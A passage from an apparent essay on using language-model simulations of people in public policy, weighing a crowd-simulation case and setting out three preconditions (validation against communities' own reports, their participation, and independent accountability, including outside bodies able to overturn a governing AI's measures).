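The evidence only partly supports these decisions. The officials judged that the simulated crowd moved like a real one leaving after an ordinary ceremony, but nobody has compared it with a crowd fleeing a storm or a bomb threat. Li and colleagues found that the trust officials gained from the ordinary case carried over to emergencies, but this doesn't show that the emergency simulation is accurate. Still, better volunteer training is cheap and easy to reverse, the officials could see what the simulation had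 missed, and they sent the expensive change to a separate review. A governing AI would make many decisions without any of these protections.

### Conditions for using simulations in policy

A simulation's usefulness also depends on who controls it. Luo and colleagues point out that a model of how immigrants respond to government measures could help design better services, or help a hostile government plan deportations. They propose three preconditions for using language-model simulations of people in policy.

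Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The historical data used to check them partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation that matches the data can reproduce that discrimination. Once its output enters an official record, later models may use it as a baseline. Luo and colleagues want developers to check such simulations against what the communities themselves report. Where that isn't possible, the official record should state prominently that the simulation doesn't apply to those groups.

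Developers should also simulate people only with their participation. Affected communities should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and should have a formal chance to dispute the results. This seems workable for a housing programme with a few thousand tenants. When the simulation covers a whole country, everyone is affected and people disagree, so participation would need something like an elected body with the power to reject the test.

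The last precondition is accountability. The record should include who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and whoever commissioned it should not control the validation. People harmed by the resulting decisions need a way to challenge them. For a governing AI, this would mean neither its developer nor the government that wants to use it could run the decisive test, and a court or another body outside the AI's control could overturn its measures.
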